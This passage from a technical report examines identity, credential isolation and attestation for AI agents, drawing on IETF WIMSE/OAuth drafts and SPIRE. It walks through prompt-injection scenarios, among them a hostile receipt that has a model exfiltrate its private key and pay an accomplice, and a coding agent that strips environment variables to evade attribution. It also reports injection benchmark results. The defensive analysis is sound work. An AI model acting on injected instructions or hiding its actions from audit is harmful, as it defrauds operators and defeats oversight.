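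The OAuth and WIMSE working groups then held a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco, which ran from 14 to 20 November. Flanagan writes that participants discussed the assumptions behind OAuth client IDs, and that the field hasn't always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. She asks what a service needs to know when an agent creates a subagent that then calls the service. She doesn't mention any decision.

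Flanagan thinks that what an agent identifier should name depends on what it will be used for. Someone assigning liability for an unauthorised purchase needs to know which parties took part and what authority they had. A website operator who only wants to offer agents a more efficient interface may not need to identify the agent at all. This seems right, and it is a reason not to require the same level of detail in every deployment.

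### Forty agents in one process

Suppose example.com gives each of its 40 departments an expense agent with its own spending limit, and runs all 40 agents in one process to save memory. SPIRE's attestation identifies only one caller, the process, so no selector can distinguish between them.

The administrator could write 40 registration entries with the same selectors, but the process would then receive all 40 certificates and private keys. An attacker who got code running in the marketing department's agent could sign requests as the legal department's agent. The separate names would help with honest record-keeping but wouldn't isolate the agents from each other.

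For real isolation, the operator has to run each agent in its own process. Each of the 40 agents could have its own pod, or they could all run on one machine as ordinary processes under different user IDs, since SPIRE can select on the user.

The platform that starts the agents could also attest to their identities, which McGuinness calls platform self-attestation. Its control plane, which creates and stops agents, signs a statement containing each agent's identifier. This is reliable only if the agents can't interfere with the control plane, so it would offer little protection if both ran in the same process.

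Carleton's design makes it easier to administer many agent identifiers. An employee who sets up an agent for a chat channel usually can't arrange credentials at the services it will call, so companies end up sharing one credential among all the agents in an installation. With this design, an administrator approves the platform's issuer once. The authorization server must then accept each new agent's identifier the first time it appears, without separate registration, though the agent's claims still determine its permissions.

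If the 40 departments had the same spending limit, one shared name and a department label in the logs would probably be enough. With different limits, the payments tool has to identify which department's agent is calling, and it shouldn't rely on a label that any code in the shared process could forge.

### A subagent that lives for two seconds

Suppose the expense agent starts a subagent to read a long hotel bill, and the subagent finishes in two seconds. Under SPIRE's defaults, a new registration entry can take up to about ten seconds to work. If the two five-second timers behind that delay run independently, the entry is ready within two seconds only about 8% of the time, so the subagent would usually finish before it could get a name.

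The subagent's short life doesn't prevent it from having its own identifier. Serverless functions may run for even less time, and they can share a name that exists before they start. The subagent could likewise use a standing name such as `/expense-agent/receipt-reader`, provided it ran under its own user ID or service account. A control plane could also sign a token with a fresh identifier almost immediately.

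Many subagents don't need an identifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that a computation may not need its own identity if it exists for a single request and an application is already responsible for it. If the receipt reader only returns text to its parent, no outside service interacts with it, so an entry in the parent's log should be enough.

At the WIMSE meeting in July, however, Karthik Rampalli described subagents that call services themselves using the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the parent. According to the IETF notes, someone asked how subagents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Subagents in the same process can do so easily, because they have access to the same private key.

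In McGuinness's draft, a subagent that needs its own access token must present its own evidence, and the new token lists both the subagent and its parent. A hijacked agent therefore can't hide its part in an action by starting subagents to carry it out.

The receipt reader may be safer with no name. It processes text from strangers and never needs to pay anyone. If it ran in a separate process that matched no registration entry, SPIRE would not issue it a credential, and a prompt injection in the hotel bill couldn't make it call the payments tool as the expense agent. The injection could still affect the text the reader returns to its parent.

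### A coding agent on an engineer's laptop

A coding agent on an engineer's laptop often runs under her account, where it can read her files and use her cloud credentials. If it deletes a storage bucket with the AWS command-line tool, the kernel records the same program and user, and AWS receives the same credentials, as if she had typed the command.

Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, demonstrates a way to distinguish the two in AWS's records. The method, published on 1 December, works on Macs:

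1. The AWS command-line tool asks a helper program for credentials.
2. The helper looks for environment variables that coding agents set when they run a command. Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`, Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`.
3. The helper sends the result to the company's identity provider. It authenticates with a private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the processor, and no other program can use that key.
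4. The identity provider returns a signed token that identifies the engineer and any agent and session.
5. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials and copies the details into CloudTrail, its log of activity in an account.

The protected key stops the agent from contacting the identity provider directly and posing as the engineer. Steele also relies on Apple's App Attest, which lets a server verify that a request came from an unmodified copy of a particular program. App Attest reached the Mac this year with macOS 27. The helper encrypts cached credentials and ties them to the result of the agent check, so an agent can't use credentials left over from the engineer's own commands.

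In Steele's sample log entry, the user is `aidan` and the agent is `amp`. It also contains the session identifier, the laptop's serial number and a note that the evidence came from environment variables. An administrator investigating a missing bucket could use the entry to find the conversation that led to the deletion. The credentials still name the engineer, with the agent and session as extra facts, much as Carleton and McGuinness attach details to a stable name.

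Steele calls the detection best-effort because a malicious agent could start the AWS tool with no environment variables and detach it from its parent process. CloudTrail would then attribute the agent's actions to the engineer alone. An agent that concealed itself this way would also bypass a rule Steele suggests, which lets an engineer read certain files but refuses her agent. A prompt injection could contain instructions for doing this. Steele presents the method more as an aid to operations than as a security barrier, and says the demonstration code is AI-generated and not closely reviewed.

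A company that needs to enforce such a rule would do better to run the coding agent under its own user account or in a virtual machine. The kernel could then tell the agent apart from the engineer, but the agent would lose easy access to her files, and that access is often the reason for running it on her laptop.

McGuinness's draft also covers local agents, with similar limits. The party that vouches for a session can confirm that it issued the session to a logged-in account and tied the session to a key, but not that the laptop is free of malware. Anyone who steals the engineer's login to the agent platform could start new sessions in her name.

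### Names that could track people

Flanagan warns that services could link a person's activities through the person's agents. This risk depends partly on how long each agent keeps the same name. Suppose a personal agent contacts an airline, a clinic and a recruiter as `wimse://agents.example/agent/7f3d`. If the three pool their records, they can match the records by that name and identify the person from the airline's ticket purchase. If the agent used a new name for each task, they would have to match on something else, such as a payment card or network address.

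Flanagan compares this to tracking people across websites, which engineers have spent years trying to limit. She notes that a service can check whether an agent has authority without learning who granted it. McGuinness advises platforms to limit an instance's lifetime to one task or session, and to avoid identifiers that become a lasting pseudonym for the user.

Changing the last part of an agent's name may not stop the name from identifying a person. Carleton requires a separate issuer for every customer, and the sample identifier includes the customer's domain, `acme.agents.platform.example`. For a large company, the domain reveals little about any one employee. But if a platform applied the same rule to individual customers, the domain would identify the person even if the rest of the name changed often.

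The path can also disclose business information. The card company can tell from `/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent` which department runs the agent and roughly what it does. In the December 2025 revision, Rosomakho and Salowey recommended paths that describe as little as possible, but according to the IETF notes from July, they had since softened the language on disclosure.

A reasonable compromise would be to give each agent a stable name inside the company and a different one for each outside service. OpenID Connect, a login standard based on OAuth, already offers this for people. The AIMS rule of one identifier per agent seems to conflict with this, although Kasselman and colleagues let agents exchange their main credential for another where a service requires it, and recommend derived tokens to reduce correlation. One drawback of separate names is that if the expense agent defrauded several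 services, they couldn't discover the pattern by comparing names, and would need example.com to connect the records.

### Retiring a name

When an agent ends, the platform can stop issuing credentials to it. In Carleton's draft, the agent may still have access for the remaining lifetime of its last signed statement plus the lifetime of any access token it obtains. The sample statement lasts five minutes, so with a one-hour access token the agent could keep access for up to 65 minutes. The authorization server gets no signal that the identifier is permanently retired, a gap that Carleton says other workload identity systems share.

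Reusing the name later may be a greater danger. Suppose example.com shuts down the expense agent, and a year later another team creates a service account called `expense-agent` in the `finance` namespace for a program that only drafts expense reports. If nobody deleted the old registration entry, SPIRE will give the new program the old SPIFFE ID. If the payments tool still has its old rule, the new program can move money. An auditor would also find the activity of two unrelated programs under one name.

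Rosomakho and Salowey advise issuers not to reassign names and recipients to treat unexpected reuse with suspicion. A recipient can hardly notice reuse, because the old and new names are identical, so the issuer has to prevent it. McGuinness forbids reassigning an identifier that is active or still relevant to an audit, while Carleton forbids reassignment altogether. Long random identifiers make accidental reuse extremely unlikely. If the company uses readable names, it needs to keep a list of the ones it has retired.

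Names for individual tasks would need to expire automatically. At 800 claims a day, example.com would retire about 290,000 names a year, too many for administrators to clean up by hand.

To shut down a long-lived agent, an administrator should delete its registration entry and remove its permissions from every service, but keep its name on record for as long as the company keeps the logs. Carleton also points out that an agent may own documents and other records that need a new owner, but leaves that problem out of scope. The draft does let platforms list their agents in the company's identity provider, which would help administrators find agents that should no longer be running.

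## Keeping credentials out of the language model's reach

SPIRE will issue the expense agent's credential to any process that matches the registration entry, whatever name example.com chooses for the agent. This is harmless for a web server, which is normally the only program in its container. Many AI agents, however, run shell commands or code that a model has just written, often in the agent's own container. Each command starts a new process, which can request a certificate from the Workload API as the agent did.

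Suppose the developers give the expense agent a tool that runs Python, so that it can add up long hotel bills. A line on a receipt causes the model to write a script that requests a certificate and sends it, with the private key, to an outside address. The script matches the expense agent's registration entry, so the SPIRE node agent gives it the certificate and key.

### Which selectors tell a script from the agent

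A process started by the agent inherits most of the properties that SPIRE can check.

| Selector | Does it distinguish the script from the agent? |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes namespace or service account | No, the whole pod shares them |
| Container name or image, Docker label | No, unless the script runs in another container |
| systemd unit | No, unless the script runs as a separate unit |
| Unix user or group | Only if the script runs under a different one |
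| Supplementary group (Linux only) | Only if the script's process isn't in that group |
| Path or SHA-256 hash of the program file | Only if a different program file runs the script |

The path and hash selectors look the most promising, but they are off by default, according to *Agent plugin*, SPIRE's documentation for its Unix plug-in. To use them, an administrator has to turn on `discover_workload_path` and give the SPIRE node agent permission to read the caller's program file. On Linux, the node agent will probably have to run as root or as the same user as the workload. If it can't read the file, attestation fails even for a legitimate AI agent. A malicious process can also overload the node agent by making it hash very large files or many small ones.

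These selectors don't help if the expense agent is itself a Python program, because the kernel reports the same interpreter, with the same hash, for the agent and the script. If the agent is a compiled program, the selectors wouldn't match a Python script, but the script might start a second copy of the agent's program with altered settings. It might also read the key from the agent's files or memory, since both run as the same user.

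Running scripts as a separate Unix user is more practical. The administrator could add `unix:uid:1000` to the expense agent's entry and have the agent start every script as user 2000. Group selectors need the same care. A sample configuration from SPIFFE gives the name `spiffe://example.com/frontend` to processes running under group 1000 on one machine. Any script the front end started without changing its group would get that name too.

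### Where the AIMS rule came from

In his June review of the AIMS draft, Sheffer asked for an explicit ban on giving the model access to credentials. He called the model the part of an agent most vulnerable to prompt injection, and warned that a compromised prompt could make it leak credentials or use them for unauthorized actions. He wanted the architecture to require the separation instead of leaving it to developers.

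Bu agreed the next day and proposed a stronger version. The part of the agent that deals with the model would be treated as processing untrusted text. A separate component would control keys, token exchange and signing. It would accept only constrained requests and could refuse them under its own policy. Even if a prompt injection took over the agent's planning, that component would still enforce its rules.

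In revision 03, Kasselman and colleagues adopted the ban but not the separate component. Their wording covers the agent's own credentials and any others it needs for tools and services, such as an API key for a receipt archive. They don't say whether a model has access to a credential if it can write code to fetch it. That should count as access, because otherwise a developer could comply just by leaving keys out of the prompt.

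They also write that the ban prevents the model from "using" the credentials. This is true only in the sense that the model can't sign anything itself. Its output still determines which requests the program signs.

There is some evidence that models leak credentials. In a test described in Okta's *Phishing the agent*, an agent told only to complete an inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business entered its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens, in the email field. The agent used a small model designed to run without the usual safeguards, so the test doesn't indicate how often a mainstream model would do this. Cequence (2026) describes three attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft running in GitHub's automation service. Attackers could steal API keys and other credentials by putting instructions in a pull request title, an issue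 or a comment. All three companies paid bug bounties.

### Four ways to separate them

Developers can enforce the rule in several ways, which they can also combine.

| Design | What enters | What it checks | What leaves | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A request with no credential | The destination, and sometimes the method | The same request with a credential added | Harmful requests to permitted destinations |
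| Signing process | A request in a fixed form, such as "reimburse receipt R-5521" | Each value, against company records | A signed payment request | Payments based on false records |
| Sandbox | Generated code and its input | Nothing about the code's purpose, but it blocks access to credentials | Text or files | False results and further prompt injections |
| Authorization on another host | A tool call and evidence of who asked for it | The user's role, the tool's inputs and the call rate | A decision, or the call with a credential added | Any harmful call the user may make |

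A proxy can run as a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod. The administrator replaces the expense agent's registration entry with one that only the proxy's container matches:

```
spire-server entry create \
  -parentID spiffe://example.com/nodes/prod \
  -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/expense-agent \
  -selector k8s:ns:finance \
  -selector k8s:sa:expense-agent \
  -selector k8s:container-name:credential-proxy
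```

SPIRL's product also distinguishes the workload's container from others in the same pod, according to the company's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor*. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which opens a mutual TLS connection to the payments tool using the agent's name. Containers in a pod share a network, so a script in the agent's container can use the proxy too, but it can't copy the key.

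Proxies that add API keys or other bearer tokens need an extra rule that ties each secret to its destination. Otherwise a prompt injection could direct the request to an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the secret there. A service that repeats request headers in its error messages could also send the secret back to the agent, where the model might read it. The proxy should also hold the key for the model provider, which Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* calls the agent's most important credential.

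If the separate signing process that Bu proposed signed any data it received, it would protect the key from copying, as a security chip does, but it would also sign an attacker's payment. It's better for the expense agent to send only a receipt number. The signing process can then look up the employee and amount and build the payment request itself.

It should also send the request, or at least sign the body. If it gave the agent a WIMSE proof token, which doesn't cover the body, a malicious script could attach that token to a different payment. Carleton's draft moves part of the signing outside the agent by having the platform's issuer sign the grant that the agent exchanges for an access token. The agent still receives the access token, so its program has to keep the token away from the model.

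A sandbox protects credentials only if the operator removes every route to them. By default, a new process inherits the `SPIFFE_ENDPOINT_SOCKET` variable. Deleting it isn't enough if the socket is still at its usual path. SPIFFE also allows the Workload API to use a TCP address, which a script could reach without a socket file. Kubernetes normally puts a service account token in each container.

It is probably simplest to run the code without a workload identity, like the receipt reader, in a separate pod with no network access or service account token. This works less well for a coding agent whose scripts need to download packages or push changes to a repository. Those scripts need network access, usually through a proxy, and can then misuse whatever the proxy permits.

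*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the decision to a gateway on another host, for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway shares a secret key with each user instead of using SPIFFE. The user signs every message with an HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the key can compute. The hash covers the user, the session, the message, the time and a random value used once. By default, the gateway rejects messages more than 300 seconds old.

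Every tool call must then cite the latest verified message in its session. The gateway applies the permissions of the user who sent that message, regardless of what the model's context contains. Its rules can restrict tools by role and limit file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of written data. An optional credential broker keeps API keys on the gateway. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway inserts the real key only after it approves the call. Because every call depends on a recent signed message, the scheme suits a chat assistant better than an expense agent that processes receipts overnight.

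### What a malicious receipt can still do

Suppose someone submits a receipt with hidden instructions for the agent to send its certificate and key to an outside address and then pay 4,000 euros to employee 2207, an accomplice.

If a script can reach the Workload API, the theft may succeed. The thief can then send payment requests from any machine that can reach the payments tool, and the requests won't appear in the agent's logs. The stolen certificate expires within an hour by default, but the script can collect each replacement while it keeps running.

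With a proxy, the script finds no key to steal, but the payment still goes through. The agent's program passes the model's request to the proxy, which sends it with a valid certificate. The Python sandbox doesn't stop the payment either, because the payment uses the agent's ordinary payments tool, not a script.

The signing process does better because it looks up the receipt, finds a claim by employee 1182 for 43.20 euros, and can't pay anyone else. But if the model read the amount off the receipt and wrote it into the database, the injection could have changed it to 4,000 at that point. The amount should therefore come from a source the model can't edit, such as the company's card statement. An employee who files a convincing fake receipt may still get paid, as they might if a human clerk handled the claim.

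A gateway like Kodathala's would block a payment to a stranger if it had a list of approved recipients, but the accomplice is an employee and would be on the list. Checking the user's identity doesn't help much either, because if a finance clerk signs the message "process today's receipts", the injected payment runs with the clerk's authority. Kodathala acknowledges that only the rules on arguments and call rates limit the damage in such cases. The paper doesn't describe a maximum payment among those rules, so example.com would have to add one.

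Misuse is still easier to contain than theft. The attacker has to work through the agent, so the operator can log every request, limit the rate, and stop the payments by stopping the agent. If each payment were 4,000 euros, a limit of ten payments an hour would still allow 40,000 euros an hour, but adding a cap of 500 euros per payment would reduce that to 5,000. Neither limit would constrain a thief with a copy of the key unless the payments tool enforced it too.

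### The aiAuthZ experiment

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which 20 researchers probed autonomous agents for two weeks. Each model could call dangerous tools and faced each scenario five times, at different randomness settings. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous call in any of the five runs. Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios because its provider limited requests.

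Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four. Across all the models, 44 of the 116 combinations of model and scenario produced a dangerous call, and the gateway blocked all of them.

That result is weak evidence of how well the gateway would work in practice. Kodathala set the caller to be someone other than the agent's owner, and every scenario needed a tool that only the owner could use, so a policy denying those tools was bound to block the calls, as Kodathala acknowledges. More usefully, the protection didn't depend on the model, whose own refusals varied widely. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, though this seems to exclude the network trip to another host.

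A comparison on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos* separates the effect of identity from that of the other rules. The full design blocked all nine. A version with rules on arguments but no check of the user's identity blocked four, and one with only delegation tokens blocked none. In the five cases that the rules on arguments didn't block, an impostor asked for something the owner was allowed to do, such as run a shell command. Without a check of who is asking, a policy has to permit that for everyone or for no one. Kodathala reimplemented the two weaker designs from descriptions of other systems, so the scores don't measure those systems directly. The score of zero is also a little unfair, since designers of delegation tokens expect operators to pair them with a policy engine.

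The test most relevant to the expense agent used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Kodathala ran 20 pairings of a task and an injection under each of three conditions: no defence, the gateway with a list of known payees, and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it.

| Model | Defence | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
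|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

No injection succeeded even without a defence, so the gateway couldn't lower the success rate. It did block seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. Kodathala attributes this to the list of payees rather than the identity check, because the injection acted with the user's authority. Any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

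The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered the completion rate without an attack from 100% to 80%. That drop suggests there were only about five tasks without an attack, so the true effect could be quite different. The drop would probably be smaller for the expense agent, which pays employees the company already knows.

In another test, a log of 500 to 48,000 tokens (short pieces of text) contained a hidden instruction to send out data. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at 500 tokens but attempted the transfer at every greater length. The five models tested made 12 attempts in total, and the gateway blocked them all because its rules don't depend on the surrounding text.

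The gateway can block only the calls it receives. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools enabled in two agent runtimes, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. An operator can disable the built-in tools, or put the agent on a network where all outbound traffic must go through the gateway. Keeping every credential in the broker is a stronger protection, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials to use.

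The broker also makes the gateway a more valuable target. Anyone who took control of the gateway could use every stored credential and could forge messages from any user, because the gateway also holds users' keys.

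## What attestation can establish about an agent

A gateway or signing process can limit what the expense agent does with its credential, but it doesn't show whether the agent still runs the program, prompt and model that example.com approved. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the program sends to the model. If someone edits it to say that every claim under 5,000 euros is valid, SPIRE keeps issuing the same certificate, because the agent's namespace and service account haven't changed.

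Engineers use the word "attestation" for checks of very different strength. Slides from the PyTorch Conference (2026) call agents' identity "attested, not configured", but the check they describe is SPIRE's ordinary query to Kubernetes, which establishes that Kubernetes started a pod under a certain service account. In hardware-backed attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software it loaded, and even the machine's administrator can't easily fake that statement. The notes from IETF's *WIMSE Working Group Meeting* (2025) record that Sheffer listed attestation among the things WIMSE didn't yet fully cover for agents. Another participant warned in the chat that the term would become as confusing in WIMSE as it is everywhere else.

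### What shapes an agent's behaviour

The table lists what determines how the expense agent behaves and which checks can verify each item. A measured image is a container image identified by a hash, which changes if any file in the image changes. "Ordinary selectors" here means properties such as the namespace, service account and user, and excludes the image, though SPIRE can match that with a selector too.

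| What shapes behaviour | Ordinary SPIRE selectors | Measured image | Hardware-backed attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Libraries | No | Those in the image | Those in the image, and others the program hashes as it loads them |
| Weights of a model the company runs itself | No | If the image contains them | If the image contains them or the program hashes them |
| Version of a remote model | No | Only which version the program requests | Only which version the program requests |
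| System prompt | No | If the image contains it | If the image contains it or the program hashes it |
| Tool list | No | If the image contains it | If the image contains it or the program hashes it |
| Memory | No | No | No |
| Current context | No | No | No |

With a measured image alone, the issuer relies on the machine to report the image's hash correctly. Hardware-backed attestation removes most of that reliance. It can also cover a prompt stored outside the image if the agent's program hashes the prompt and includes the hash in its evidence. The issuer can trust the prompt's hash because the hardware attests to which program calculated it.

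A hash is useful only if there is an approved value to compare it with. That works for a fixed prompt, but a prompt that includes today's date has a new hash every day, so the developers would have to hash the template instead. Memory may change after every claim, and the context changes with every receipt, so nobody can approve their hashes in advance.

Measurements also usually describe software at the moment it loads. If the expense agent runs a Python script that the model has just written, the measurement covers the Python interpreter but not the script.

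### From a measurement to a credential

Hardware-backed attestation often uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel and AMD both sell processors with this feature. An expense agent in a TEE could get its credential in five steps:

1. The processor measures the agent's software by hashing it as it loads.
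2. The agent generates a key pair inside the TEE. The processor signs evidence containing the measurements and the agent's public key.
3. A separate service, called a verifier, checks the signature and compares the measurements with approved values.
4. The verifier signs a result that states what it found and includes the public key.
5. The issuer checks the result against its policy. If the result passes, the issuer signs a certificate or WIT for that public key. Otherwise the agent gets no credential.

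*Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026) describes this sequence and two variants in which a broker releases an existing key or credential. The draft (revision 02, 21 July 2026) is meant for companies that can't easily change the services their workloads call. Its extreme example is a hypothetical old COBOL program connected to the network through virtual paper tape. The payments tool receives an ordinary certificate and needs no software for reading evidence.

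This seems the most practical way to introduce hardware evidence, because only the agent and its issuer have to change. But the payments tool can verify only that the agent passed the issuer's checks, so it can't apply a stricter policy to large payments.

The issuer's information can also go out of date. Novak and colleagues warn that if a cloud provider moves a running agent from Germany to France, the agent may keep a credential that lists its country as Germany.

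### One key for identical copies

SPIRE's node agent generates the expense agent's private key and keeps a copy, so anyone who controls the machine can read it. *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, draft of 14 April 2026) proposes a way to keep the key from the machine's operator when identical copies of a workload run in trusted execution environments (TEEs).

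Before any copy of the agent starts, example.com chooses the agent's identity and works out the attestation result a genuine copy would produce. A key store, such as a hardware security module, generates the agent's signing key and encrypts it with a second key. It releases the second key only to a workload whose attestation result matches the expected one. The credential authority then issues a certificate for the signing key. Example.com can send the certificate and the encrypted signing key to any machine, because a thief can't use them without the second key.

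When a copy of the agent starts, it generates a temporary key pair in its TEE and includes the public key in its evidence. The verifier returns a result, which the agent forwards to the key store. If the result matches, the key store encrypts the second key so that only this copy can read it. The copy can then decrypt the signing key and use the certificate.

All the copies share one signing key, which creates what Novak and Birkholz call a "break-one-break-all" threat. They suggest giving each group of copies its own key, for example one per data centre zone. If example.com ran ten copies in each of four zones, a leaked key would compromise ten copies instead of 40. In their July draft, Novak and colleagues concede that sharing private keys is unorthodox but defend it for workloads that have to scale quickly, because an outside issuer might mistake hundreds of sudden credential requests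 for a denial-of-service attack.

The profile suits an expense agent that starts every claim with an empty context, since its copies are interchangeable. It fits less well if each copy builds up its own memory, and Novak and Birkholz exclude long-lived workloads that have their own keys. They also require the identity to include every attribute the receiving service needs to decide whether to authorize a request. If the payments tool based that decision partly on the prompt version, each new prompt would need a new identity, and someone would have to update the tool's rules to match.

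A firmware upgrade changes the measurements without making the agent less safe, so a check that required an exact match would lock out every copy. Novak and Birkholz want verifiers to tolerate harmless changes like this but haven't decided how.

### Where a remote model breaks the chain

If another company hosts the model, a measurement of the expense agent can show which model version its program requests and which address it calls, but not which weights produced the answer. The provider could change the weights behind a version name or send some requests to a smaller model without changing the agent's evidence.

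To close this gap, the provider would have to attest its own servers and let customers match the measurements to a published model version. The expense agent's program could then check the provider's evidence before sending a receipt. Without that evidence, example.com has to trust the version name the provider reports.

Running the model in-house helps with attesting the weights, but the model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU) outside the TEE's protected memory. Sharma's *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) leaves the GPU untrusted and checks the model's output instead. At each step, the model produces a score for every possible next piece of text. A filter inside the TEE sets the score of anything outside the company's rules to minus infinity, so the program can't select it. For the expense agent, those rules might allow only payment requests in a fixed format.

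The filter works with any model's scores, but most hosted models don't give customers all the scores it needs. Sharma also notes that a request can follow the rules and still do harm, in which case the system would carry it out and record it as compliant.

Sharma has tested the design only as a formal model. A model checker, which explores the possible states of a system, found no violations in 324 distinct states. The design's target of less than a millisecond per check still needs testing on real hardware.

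### A test of model and prompt checks

Nguyen and Husain (2026) built and tested a software version of these checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Before calling the model, their system compares the agent's current model, a web search tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values, and refuses the request if any of them differs.

The testbed simulates eight organisations, though the attack experiments used only two. Each attack was run three times for every combination of five wordings and five models, for up to 75 trials. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

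| Attack | Stopped before adding attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 100% |
| Alter the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Replace the web search tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Hide an instruction in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Before Nguyen and Husain added attestation, most of the attacks that failed did so because the model refused to cooperate. Nothing stopped the attack that replaced the model, because the substitute performed its task as usual.

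The checks were almost bound to get perfect scores, because the system recorded the approved values and then compared them with values that the experimenters had deliberately changed. The checks also ran in the same process as the agent, without a TEE or security chip, so an attacker who controlled that process could probably have bypassed them.

Some of the tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini, run on their providers' servers, so the model check could only have compared those models' names or settings. It would detect an engineer at example.com switching the agent to a cheaper model, but not a provider substituting a cheaper model under the same name.

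The result for hidden instructions is the most useful for the expense agent. Reading a malicious receipt doesn't change the program, prompt, tools or model, so the checks have nothing to detect. The models behind the 52% average also differed widely. In the test without defences, two of the five never resisted the injection and another resisted 93% of the time. Most were small models from 2024, so current models may do better.

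The checks added little delay. Comparing the model and tool took 0.2 microseconds, not counting the prompt hash, and all of ATI's identity, attestation and policy checks together took about 174 microseconds per request. Hardware-backed attestation is far slower, taking more than 200 milliseconds per round trip according to Sharma. ATI also didn't seem to interfere with normal work, since agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with it and 91% without it.

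Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package that uses WIMSE token formats. The issuer writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, and every request carries a signed report of what the agent is running now. The agent's own host produces that report, so a compromised host can falsify it. The test results come from the simulation and don't cover this package.

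### Fresh evidence in every request

In his June review of AIMS, Sheffer suggested that posture checks could accompany individual messages. Four days later, *WIMSE Workload Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, 2026), an individual draft at revision 00, described a possible mechanism. Reddy and Ritz wanted the evidence to pass through a gateway. Other IETF proposals tie evidence to a TLS connection, which ends at the gateway, so the payments tool behind it never receives proof of the agent's state.

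Under their proposal, a payment would work like this:

1. The expense agent creates a proof token with a new random identifier, the `jti`.
2. It obtains evidence from its TEE that includes the `jti` and the agent's public key.
3. It sends its WIT, the proof token and the evidence to the payments tool in HTTP headers.
4. The tool checks the WIT and the proof token, then sends the evidence, `jti` and public key to a verifier.
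5. The verifier confirms that the `jti` and key in the evidence match. The tool then applies its own policy to the verifier's result.

The agent can also contact the verifier itself and attach the signed result. Either way, a verifier must check separate evidence for each payment, because the evidence has to contain that payment's `jti`. An attacker at the gateway could remove the evidence, so a tool that requires attestation must reject any request without it.

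The evidence covers the platform and how it protects the agent's private key. Reddy and Ritz don't require it to cover the model or the prompt. The evidence also doesn't protect the payment details, because the proof token doesn't cover the request body. HTTP signatures do cover the body, and Reddy and Ritz say their headers also work with those signatures, but they define freshness only through the proof token's `jti`.

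The draft drew objections when Reddy presented it at the WIMSE meeting in July. According to the IETF notes, one participant argued that the evidence must be tied to the session and mentioned a known vulnerability of this kind. Reddy replied that the random identifier already ties it to the request. Another participant, apparently Birkholz, thought attesting a platform and a key together was very complex and perhaps impossible.

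Neither this draft nor the two by Novak and Birkholz contain test results. This draft also uses the proof token's old HTTP header, so it needs an update to match the current specifications.

### How quickly evidence goes stale

Suppose the expense agent passes attestation at 10:00. At 10:10 it reads a receipt containing malicious instructions to make a payment, and at 10:11 it sends the payment. Fresh evidence attached to that payment would pass, as would the agent's certificate renewal at 10:30, because the software hasn't changed. More frequent checks therefore don't detect a prompt injection.

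Short certificate lifetimes help when someone changes the agent or its machine. Suppose an attacker edits the prompt file and the issuer checks the prompt only at renewal. By default, SPIRE renews a certificate every 30 minutes, when it has 30 minutes left. The issuer would refuse the altered agent at the next renewal, but the agent could keep making payments until its current certificate expired. That would take 30 minutes if the edit came just before a renewal, 60 minutes if it came just after one, and 45 minutes on average.

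Ten-minute certificates, renewed every five minutes, would cut that average to seven and a half minutes. The issuer in the earlier deployment with 50,000 identities would then handle about 167 renewals per second. If each took 200 milliseconds to attest, about 33 attestations would be in progress at any moment. That load seems manageable, but a verifier outage would begin stopping agents within five minutes.

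Including evidence in every message could reveal the edited prompt at the next payment. An agent that already waits seconds for each model response can probably tolerate the 200 milliseconds that attestation adds to a payment. If it also made 50 quick database reads per claim, one after another, attesting each read would add ten seconds. As a compromise, Sharma proposes attesting once every 60 seconds and making only a quick local comparison in between. If the system can't attest again in time, the agent stops.

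Fresh evidence can contain an old measurement, because the processor may sign a new statement, with a new random value, about software it measured when the agent started. The agent's program has to hash the prompt again to detect an edit. If an attacker uses a bug to change the program in memory, the original measurement may still look correct.

Short-lived certificates are probably enough when the expense agent is only reading receipts. Per-message evidence might be worthwhile for unusually large payments, provided the agent also signs the amount and recipient.

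### Posture assessment in AIMS

AIMS requires much less, since it assesses posture only when a credential is issued or renewed, and each company chooses the signals. Kasselman and colleagues say one signal may be enough when the risk is low, while riskier deployments may need several independent ones. They don't prescribe an evidence format or a verifier.

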